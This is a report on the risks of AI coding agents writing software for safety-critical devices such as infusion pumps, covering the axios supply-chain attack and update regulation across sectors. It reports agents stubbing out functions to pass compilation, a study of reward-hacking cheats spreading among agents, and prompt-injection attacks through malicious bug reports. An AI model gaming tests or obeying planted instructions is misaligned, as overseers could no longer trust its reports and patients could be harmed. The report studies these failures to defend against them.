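Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from web and business software.

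### The axios compromise

Axios is a free component that web programs use to exchange data with servers. According to Cisco Talos, Axios has up to 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4.

The project had already adopted a safer way to publish, in which the build service gets a temporary credential for each release. But according to the security company Halborn, the attacker had stolen a long-lived access token that still worked. The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and, Datadog Security Labs reports, used it to delete users' warnings.

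Both versions included a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose name imitated that of a well-known encryption library. It ran as soon as anyone installed axios and gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The United Nations University warns that the installed files looked clean afterwards, so an inspection would find nothing.

npm removed both versions after about three hours, but update bots had been much faster. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* traces how the malicious versions spread through public repositories. Dependabot made the first change only five minutes after the release. At least 895 repositories switched to a malicious version, of which 527 were still available when GitGuardian examined them. In 313 of those, the change went straight into a branch of the code. The other 214 received it as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody has to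 accept, or "merge". Bots opened 154 of these pull requests. Projects merged 95 of the 154 into their main code, and in 50 cases a bot did the merging without any human involvement.

One of these projects was JHipster, which generates the starting code for web applications. Dependabot proposed the malicious version 40 minutes after its release, and JHipster's automatic system merged it 16 minutes later. The system accepted any Dependabot proposal that left the first number of the version unchanged. By convention, developers raise that number when an update is incompatible with earlier versions. This rule can reduce accidental breakages, but it does not protect against attackers, because they choose the version number.

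GitGuardian counted changed files, so its figure may not match the number of infected machines. Some projects may never have installed the version they listed. Others could have been infected without merging the update, because automatic tests often install a proposed version before anyone reviews it. Those tests should therefore run on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

Bots can also undo a project's precautions. Some projects had used a hash to specify the exact revision of trivy-action, a security-scanning component that was attacked earlier that month. GitGuardian found cases in which the Renovate bot replaced that hash with the hash of the malicious revision.

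A three-day cooldown would have kept both axios versions out. So would a rule that accepts only releases from the project's usual build service, because the attacker published both versions directly from the stolen account, according to Datadog Security Labs. Bots are still useful for finding fixes quickly, so a device maker can let a bot propose a new version and require a person to accept it.

### Does AI write worse code?

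*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sudden drop in quality at a business software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, as the average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with co-workers as a control. It estimates that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, though developers chose when to start.

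The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, even though AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end. He and colleagues accept that this measure misses many defects and that they cannot rule out a drop in quality. This gap is serious for a pump, because nobody would have reverted the faulty 16-bit dose check until somebody noticed it.

Results also vary between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents with 4,027 from people, in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects reverted 11.5% of the merged human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of the changes from Devin. A search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found them in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Such a search cannot find most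 security flaws, and people may have given the agents easier tasks.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that agents picked dependency versions with known vulnerabilities 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. Of these vulnerable choices, 37% of the agents' and 13% of people's could be fixed only by moving to a new major version, which may require changes elsewhere in the program.

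Laboratory tests of security give much worse results. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 186 tasks from real projects. The best agent, using the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. These figures do not show that people do better, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability.

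Newer models have improved more at making code work than at making it secure. The security company Endor Labs ran an extended version of the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 84.4% of the tasks, but only 7.8% of its solutions were also secure. The consultancy Uvik later listed Claude Fable 5 as having the highest secure score, at 29%. Some of these scores may be too high, since Compagna (2026) found that some agents had recalled or looked up the published fixes. On an easier set of tasks, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, which has barely changed over four rounds of testing. Endor Labs and Veracode both sell security products.

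### Old flaws as templates

The test closest to device firmware used C and C++, in which much embedded software is written. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 places in real projects where a memory error had once occurred, removed the code there and asked an agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

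GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the original error in 91% of its attempts when the nearby code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (both released in 2026), did worse near insecure code, by an average of 35 percentage points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Twenty tasks are a small sample, but the result matters to makers of long-lived devices. A pump maker may have 15 years of code, with the same check missing in dozens of places. Adding the check before an agent starts work would fix the existing flaws and remove bad examples that the agent might copy.

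### More changes than people can read

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each reviewer probably had roughly three and a half times as many lines to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
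|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Open-source projects have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI help received no explicit review before the projects closed them.

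AI-written code may also take more work to review. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no extra rounds, but in their data AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI laboratories to check that people understand the code they approve. The people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Nobody has yet shown that these audits reduce defects, but a pump maker could easily try one by asking the engineer who approved a dose check what happens to an order of 700 micrograms a minute for 100 minutes.

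The maker can also limit how many changes go into each release. If its reviewers can carefully read 2,000 lines a month, an agent that writes 20,000 only lengthens the review queue, unless the maker accepts less careful reading.

### When the author also writes the tests

An agent often writes the tests for its own code. If it misreads "micrograms" as "milligrams", it may set the wrong dose limit and write a test that passes because it expects that limit.

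Suppose an agent misreads one requirement in 50. If someone else writes the tests and independently misreads requirements at the same rate, both will misread about one requirement in 2,500. If the agent writes both the code and the tests from a single reading, the tests will miss all of its misreadings, which affect one requirement in 50.

An agent may also fail to test for requirements nobody stated. In the *SecureVibe* (2026) trials, agents that produced insecure code were less likely to plan or test for unstated security requirements. A pump maker should therefore have somebody else write the safety tests from the original requirement, preferably before the agent begins.

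The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows how much a good set of existing tests can achieve. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used about 64 copies of an AI agent at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the existing tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the team could run them unchanged on the new version. The tests made more than a million separate checks, and the team skipped or deleted none of them.

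When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, the agents tried a shortcut, replacing some troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. In one, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished program, so the feature failed for users even though it worked in the developers' version. A pump maker should therefore test the exact file it will ship, even if a test version has already passed.

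Sumner's team later ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed Bun's parsers (the parts that read files) 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. Bun (2026) announced the release on 20 August, three months after the merge. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI model, so Bun's account is not neutral. But Prisma, a hosting company, tested the new version for two kinds of failure it had met in the old one and reports that both were gone.

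Bun's agents had an unusually clear target because the new program had to do what the old one did. Agents writing code for a new dose limit would have no earlier version to match.

### Can one AI check another?

For each agent writing code, Sumner used at least two others to look for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught several memory errors that the compiler had accepted.

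This is useful, but it is not an independent check, especially when the author and reviewer are copies of one model. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code the agents had written, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases.

Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly, by reporting the test or submitting correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code to fool the test, which the instructions forbade.

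When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. But rejecting cheats didn't always stop other agents from copying them. After seeing the cheats in the shared record, almost all marked "rejected", 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

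Vaid tested how agents write code, but did not test whether seeing accepted cheats makes an AI reviewer more lenient. That is a reasonable worry if the reviewer reads the same record as the agents that write the code. A device maker can reduce the risk by giving each reviewer only the change and the original requirement, and by using a model from another company. The maker should also rely on checks that work in a completely different way, such as a proof checker or a test rig.

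### Hostile text and packages

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in something the agent will read. For example, a false bug report about the pump's wireless module might ask whoever fixes it to install a "diagnostic" package first. An agent might install the package even though a programmer might find the request odd.

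In IssueTrojanBench, a test summarised by Uvik, malicious bug reports succeeded against coding agents 66.5% of the time. Instructions in ordinary text worked in 72.2% of cases, but those in less prominent places, such as an image description, worked in 16.7%.

An agent can also install malware without any hidden instruction. In March 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, was in circulation. In a case GitGuardian investigated, an AI agent updated the list of dependencies in an experimental project, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. The company running the project was not monitoring it and discovered the infection only because the computer was unusually busy.

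Some advice for coding agents makes this risk worse. Models often choose old versions of dependencies because those were current when the models were trained. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that blocks any version except the newest. During the three hours of the axios attack, such a tool would have rejected the safe version as out of date and recommended the malicious one. A better rule is to take the newest version that is at least three days old, with an exception for confirmed security fixes. The maker also has to apply the rule to every installation tool on the machine, because an agent may use a different tool from the one the programmers use.

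### Which defences depend on the author?

| Defence | Does it depend on who wrote the change? | What is different with an automated author |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a known contributor | Yes | Months of good work do not show how an agent will respond to hostile text |
| Two-person review | Yes | People have less time per change, and two copies of one model may miss the same error |
| Tests | Yes, if the author also writes them | One misreading can affect both the code and the tests |
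| Formal verification | No, if someone else controls the specification | An agent can also write the proof |
| Signature, build record, rebuilding | No | Nothing; these do not detect a fault in the source code |
| Staged rollout | No | More frequent releases overlap, so it is harder to tell which one caused a failure |
| Activation delay | No | Inspectors have more to examine in the same time |
| Containment | No | Nothing, as long as the agent cannot alter the barrier |

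Defences that examine the finished program or limit what it can do depend least on who wrote it. A separate chip that cuts the pump's motor at 10,000 micrograms works equally well whether a person, an agent or an attacker wrote the firmware. A maker that uses agents heavily should therefore strengthen these defences first.

### Separate powers to write, approve and sign

Two-person review can still work if the agent has no way to act as the second person. For the pump, the maker could arrange the work like this:

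1. The agent works on an isolated machine with no signing keys and can install packages only from the maker's own approved collection.
2. It has its own account, which can propose changes but not merge them. If it used a programmer's account, it might be able to approve its own work, and the records would name the wrong author.
3. The server rejects any proposal from the agent that alters the safety tests, the specification, the build settings or the rules for review. Only people can change these.
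4. An engineer reads the change and approves it with a physical security key that somebody has to touch.
5. A separate computer signs the firmware only if it comes from the approved source code.

The system has to enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or misunderstand a written instruction. Early in the Bun rewrite, agents working in the same folder disrupted one another with commands that set aside or discarded unsaved work, and Sumner told them to stop using those commands. Later, when heavy tests threatened to overload the machine, Sumner decided that the tests needed stronger isolation than a request could provide and had the operating system limit their memory and processor use.

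The maker should also record which model and exact version wrote each change, the instructions it was given and the outside material it read. If a version is later found to tend to leave out bounds checks, the maker can then find every change it wrote. The platform that runs the agent should write this record, since an agent under an attacker's influence could write a false one. The record does not make the work reproducible, because the same model can produce different code from the same instructions.

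### What makers of critical software permit

Sun and colleagues cite the Linux kernel as a security-critical project with a formal policy on AI-assisted changes. Linux runs in many cars and some medical devices. Its policy allows AI-written code but forbids AI tools from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, where a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the change. A person must review the code, add that line and take full responsibility. Under the policy, contributors should also name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line.

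These rules keep a person accountable and make AI-written changes easier to find later. They depend on contributors being honest and careful, though.

Makers of pumps, cars and aircraft rarely publish rules of this kind, so it is hard to know how much AI-written code their products already contain. A hospital could ask for this information in its purchase contract, including who wrote the safety tests and who approved the code.

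## What do safety regulators require of updates?

Regulators ask how the maker tested a change, what records the maker kept, and whether the change alters something they have already approved. They rarely ask whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. The same kind of security fix may need official approval in an aircraft but not in an electricity substation.

### Cars under the UN regulations

In the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs official approval for each type of vehicle it sells. United Nations Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on updates make software part of that approval. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the VCA, explains that officials audit the carmaker's management system and interview the people involved.

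In the EU, Regulation 155 has covered new types of car since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024. Regulation 156 is being phased in. Since 7 July 2026 it has applied to every new complete vehicle whose maker sends updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. It will apply from July 2029 to vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a van with a body built on another maker's chassis.

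Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to manage the threats it lists, including a stolen signing key, an attack on the update server, and software that someone altered before the update process began, as happened at SolarWinds.

Regulation 156 is more specific. According to the text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the maker must identify which vehicles an update is for, check it against their last known configuration, and find out which other systems depend on the one that is changing. The last step matters because changing one system can disrupt another, as when the 2025 Jeep update changed the communications unit but disrupted the hybrid drive. The maker must also record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval for it, and confirmation that it passed its tests.

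The Regulation counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so a carmaker could not skip these steps by calling a file "data", as CrowdStrike did. It requires makers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates but does not prescribe digital signatures. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but later causes a fault, such as a loss of power on a motorway.

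The maker first decides whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, the approval authority can accept the change, ask for new tests or refuse to extend the approval. The authority can also withdraw the maker's management certificate, which lasts at most three years. Drivers must be able to get information about an update beforehand, but the Regulation gives them no right to refuse it.

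Regulators are still adapting an approval system designed for cars that stayed the same after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would add provisions on software updates to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. Carmakers could then seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road. The UN's expert group discussed the proposal in September 2026 but did not adopt it then.

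Governments also disagree about which authority should supervise a vehicle maker. According to the document log of GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, Germany reported enforcement problems after one authority certified a maker's management system and another approved the vehicle. Germany wanted a single authority to do both. Britain objected in April 2026 that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, but both countries joined a common proposal in May.

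The United States does not apply these regulations. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator acts mainly through recalls, so nobody outside the company had to approve the Jeep update before its release.

### China's filing system

China requires makers of connected cars to report every wireless update to the government before release. In February 2025, a notice from two ministries set four classes of update, which CMS describes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*.

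| Type of update | What the maker needs first |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | A filing |
| Changes those parameters | A product change permit and a filing |
| Concerns autonomous driving | A separate permit |
| Corrects a defect or carries out a recall | The recall procedure; the maker must also stop making and selling the defective cars |

The recall class prevents makers from quietly repairing a dangerous fault. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that in February 2026 NIO filed a recall of 246,229 cars whose screens could go blank while the car was moving, and repaired them with a wireless update. The owner of a Chinese car can also refuse an update, because the maker needs the user's confirmation before installing it.

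The notice has no penalties of its own. CMS points to existing law, under which a maker can be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $28,000) if it fails to file recall plans and ignores an order to do so. That is a trivial sum for a carmaker, but a company can lose its licence for more serious breaches.

China's mandatory technical standard, SAMR's *General technical requirements for software update of vehicles* (2024), has applied since 1 January 2026 and largely follows UN Regulation 156. *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reports a stricter draft that would forbid manufacturers from sending users software they have not fully tested. Manufacturers could use a staged rollout as a final check, but not in place of their own tests. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on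 strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* (2025) lists no later step.

### Aircraft

Aviation has the strictest rules on changes. In Europe, the manufacturer classifies each change to an approved design as major or minor. EASA must approve major changes, but companies it has authorised can approve their own minor ones. The FAA makes a similar distinction in the United States.

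Manufacturers normally show that software is fit for approval by following DO-178C, a standard from the US industry body RTCA that both agencies accept. It has five levels, based on what would happen if the software failed. Software at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, has to meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them.

At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if an alarm sounds when a door is open or the cabin pressure is low, the tests must include a case where only the door triggers the alarm, one where only the pressure does, and one where neither does. When the software changes, engineers analyse which other parts the change could affect and repeat the relevant work.

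DO-178C also requires an index of every file that makes up the program and instructions for building it. Before approval, the company's quality staff confirm that they can regenerate the program from the archived source code. This resembles what a rebuilder does, but the company does it for itself and publishes nothing.

DO-178C is mainly about mistakes, so a companion standard, DO-326A, covers deliberate attacks. Under DO-326A, the manufacturer identifies who could tamper with the aircraft's systems and how, estimates the effect on safety, and shows that the protections are adequate. Depending on the result, this may or may not lead to signed updates. EASA has required a security assessment of new large aircraft designs since 2021. For years, the FAA instead set special conditions for individual designs. It proposed a general rule in August 2024.

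Either agency can ground aircraft even after the software is approved. Both grounded Airbus A320s until airlines removed suspect software that had already gone through the approval process.

### Medical devices

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company that wants to sell such a device must give FDA:

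- a plan for finding and fixing security holes after sale
- evidence of processes that keep the device reasonably secure, including regular updates and faster ones for critical holes
- a software bill of materials listing commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components

The law applies when a company asks FDA to authorise a device, so it does not cover a pump already in use unless the maker submits a change. Hospitals keep pumps for a long time, so many will remain uncovered for years.

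Section 524B does not mention signatures, but FDA's guidance recommends that devices reject any update without valid cryptographic authentication and block unauthorised downgrades. The guidance, reissued in June 2025 with a new part on section 524B, also suggests that a manufacturer could sign special permission for a downgrade in exceptional cases. It is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade FDA that another method is as good.

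Most pumps reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The new hard dose limit would probably need one, because it changes how the pump prevents an overdose. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, does not need one. The maker tests the change, records why it did not file a new 510(k), and releases it.

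The FDA can keep a new device off the market and order a recall of a dangerous one. It does not normally see a pure security fix before release. The hospital then decides when to install the fix.

### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Unlike the other rules, NERC's apply to the operator that installs an update rather than the company that makes it.

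A standard called CIP-010 requires operators to verify the identity of the source and the integrity of the file before installing new software, but only if the supplier provides a way to do so. If the supplier publishes neither a signature nor a hash, the operator can install the file unchecked. A related standard, CIP-013, requires operators to plan for such checks when they buy equipment.

Operators must also confirm that a change does not weaken their security controls. For the most important systems, such as large control centres, they must test the change first. They record the software and security patches on each system and update the record within 30 days of a change. No regulator approves individual updates. NERC and its regional bodies audit the records later and can fine an operator.

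NERC also sets deadlines for security patches in CIP-007. An operator must check for new patches at least every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to install each one that applies or write a dated plan to reduce the risk some other way.

The rules on checking software cover systems with a high or medium impact on the grid. Most wind and solar farms are too small to qualify, so the rules would not usually cover farms like those attacked in Poland. In September 2025 the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to strengthen its supply-chain standards within 18 months.

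### Other products in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, from thermostats to industrial controllers. It excludes cars, aircraft and medical devices that have their own EU rules. Its duties arrive in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report security holes that attackers are using, and serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
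| 11 December 2027 | Makers must meet the security and update requirements |

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, distribute the fixes securely, and keep a machine-readable list of at least the product's direct dependencies. They will normally have to support a product for at least five years. Security updates should install automatically by default where appropriate, but the Act's introduction exempts industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. National authorities will be able to order a product off the market.

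The Act leaves most technical choices to makers and to standards bodies. ENISA's May 2026 draft is meant to help smaller companies make those choices, but following it does not prove that they comply. It recommends signatures, protection against downgrades, testing before release and a way to recover from a failed installation. It recommends signed build records only for products that need more assurance.

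### What the rules have in common

Every set of rules addresses tampering to some extent, but none requires makers to use all the main defences. *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed frameworks for protecting software supply chains and found that few fully address how particular sectors operate.

| Rules | Signature check | Staged rollout | Rollback | Component list | Re-approval after a change | Independent rebuilding |
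|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 155 and 156 | Authenticity required; method left open | No | Previous version or safe state if a wireless update fails | Versions of approved software, not every component | If it affects approved characteristics | No |
| China, cars | As in the UN rules | No | As in the UN rules | Software versions, not every component | If it changes main parameters or autonomous driving | No |
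| Aviation | If the security assessment calls for it | No | No general duty | Full index of the program's files | Yes; authorised companies approve minor changes | No; the maker must be able to rebuild |
| FDA | Recommended in guidance | No | Guidance covers only unauthorised downgrades | Yes | If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No |
| NERC | Source and integrity, if the supplier provides a method | No | Recovery plans and backups | Installed programs and patches | No | No |
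| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Integrity protection and secure distribution | No | No explicit duty | At least direct dependencies | If the change is substantial; most security fixes are exempt | No |

None of these rules requires a staged rollout, an independent rebuild or a set delay before activation. China's filing requirement comes closest to a delay, but it sets no minimum waiting period for examining the code. None of the rules requires formal verification either, though a supplement to DO-178C lets manufacturers use proofs in place of some tests.

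The failure to require staged rollouts is the hardest omission to justify, because staged rollouts catch crude faults well and makers can introduce them without publishing source code or buying new hardware. Independent rebuilding is harder to require because few makers of safety-critical devices have reproducible builds. A regulator could begin by asking that an outside laboratory successfully rebuild the software once, at the time of approval.

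### Should a security fix need new approval?

People who favour re-approval can point to recalls caused by software changes. FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change made after the device first went on sale. The figures are old and do not show how many of these changes FDA had reviewed, but they make it hard to argue that updates deserve less scrutiny than the original product.

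The argument against reviewing every fix is that review takes time. FDA's current goal for 510(k) decisions is an average of 112 days. In Garrity's data on security holes that attackers used in early 2026, the median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days. If every fix needed a 112-day review, more than half of those holes would have been under attack before the review ended. The risk to a given pump is much smaller than this suggests, because attackers never use most holes.

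A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that a fix is itself harmful, q the chance that a review would catch this, L the loss if a harmful fix gets through, h the expected harm from each day without the fix, and D the length of the review in days. Review is worthwhile if

p q L > h D

Suppose one fix in 100 is harmful and review catches half of those. A 112-day review is then worthwhile only if a harmful fix does more damage than 22,400 days without a good one (112 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5)). Review might be worthwhile for a fix that could stop every pump at once, but probably not for a small correction to the wireless module. Regulators do not publish figures for either rate, so both sides are guessing.

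The FDA and the EU both exempt most pure security fixes, so whether a change is exempt depends heavily on how the maker classifies it. Makers can misclassify changes, as CrowdStrike and Nokia did, and a maker in a hurry has a reason to. An exempt fix can also contain a mistake unrelated to security.

Exemptions may also speed up updates less than their supporters hope. The FDA has long told manufacturers that it does not normally need to review routine security fixes. Yet when Unit 42 examined data on more than 200,000 hospital infusion pumps in 2022, 75% had known security gaps, and about half were vulnerable to two flaws made public in 2019. Approval rules cannot explain most of that delay if the fixes did not need approval. The practical obstacles that slow drug-library updates probably matter more.

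There are ways to reduce the conflict. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must release security fixes separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. If the pump maker put the wireless fix and the new dose limit in one release, the fix would have to wait for the review of the limit. US law also lets a device maker get a plan for future changes authorised and then make those changes without a new submission. Regulators could also exempt a fix from review only if the maker releases it in stages and reports the results, which would replace some of the lost scrutiny and delay the fix by days instead of months.

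No published study appears to show that any of these rules has reduced the number of bad updates. China's recall figures are weak evidence at most. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports 190 vehicle recalls in 2025, the year the notice on updates took effect, which was 18.5% fewer than in 2024. But that total includes mechanical faults, and the fall could mean that regulators found fewer defects. Makers carried out 13 of the recalls through wireless updates, covering 1.756 million vehicles, about a quarter of those recalled. To measure the effect of the rules, regulators would have to publish how many updates makers released, how many went wrong, and which of those had gone through review.
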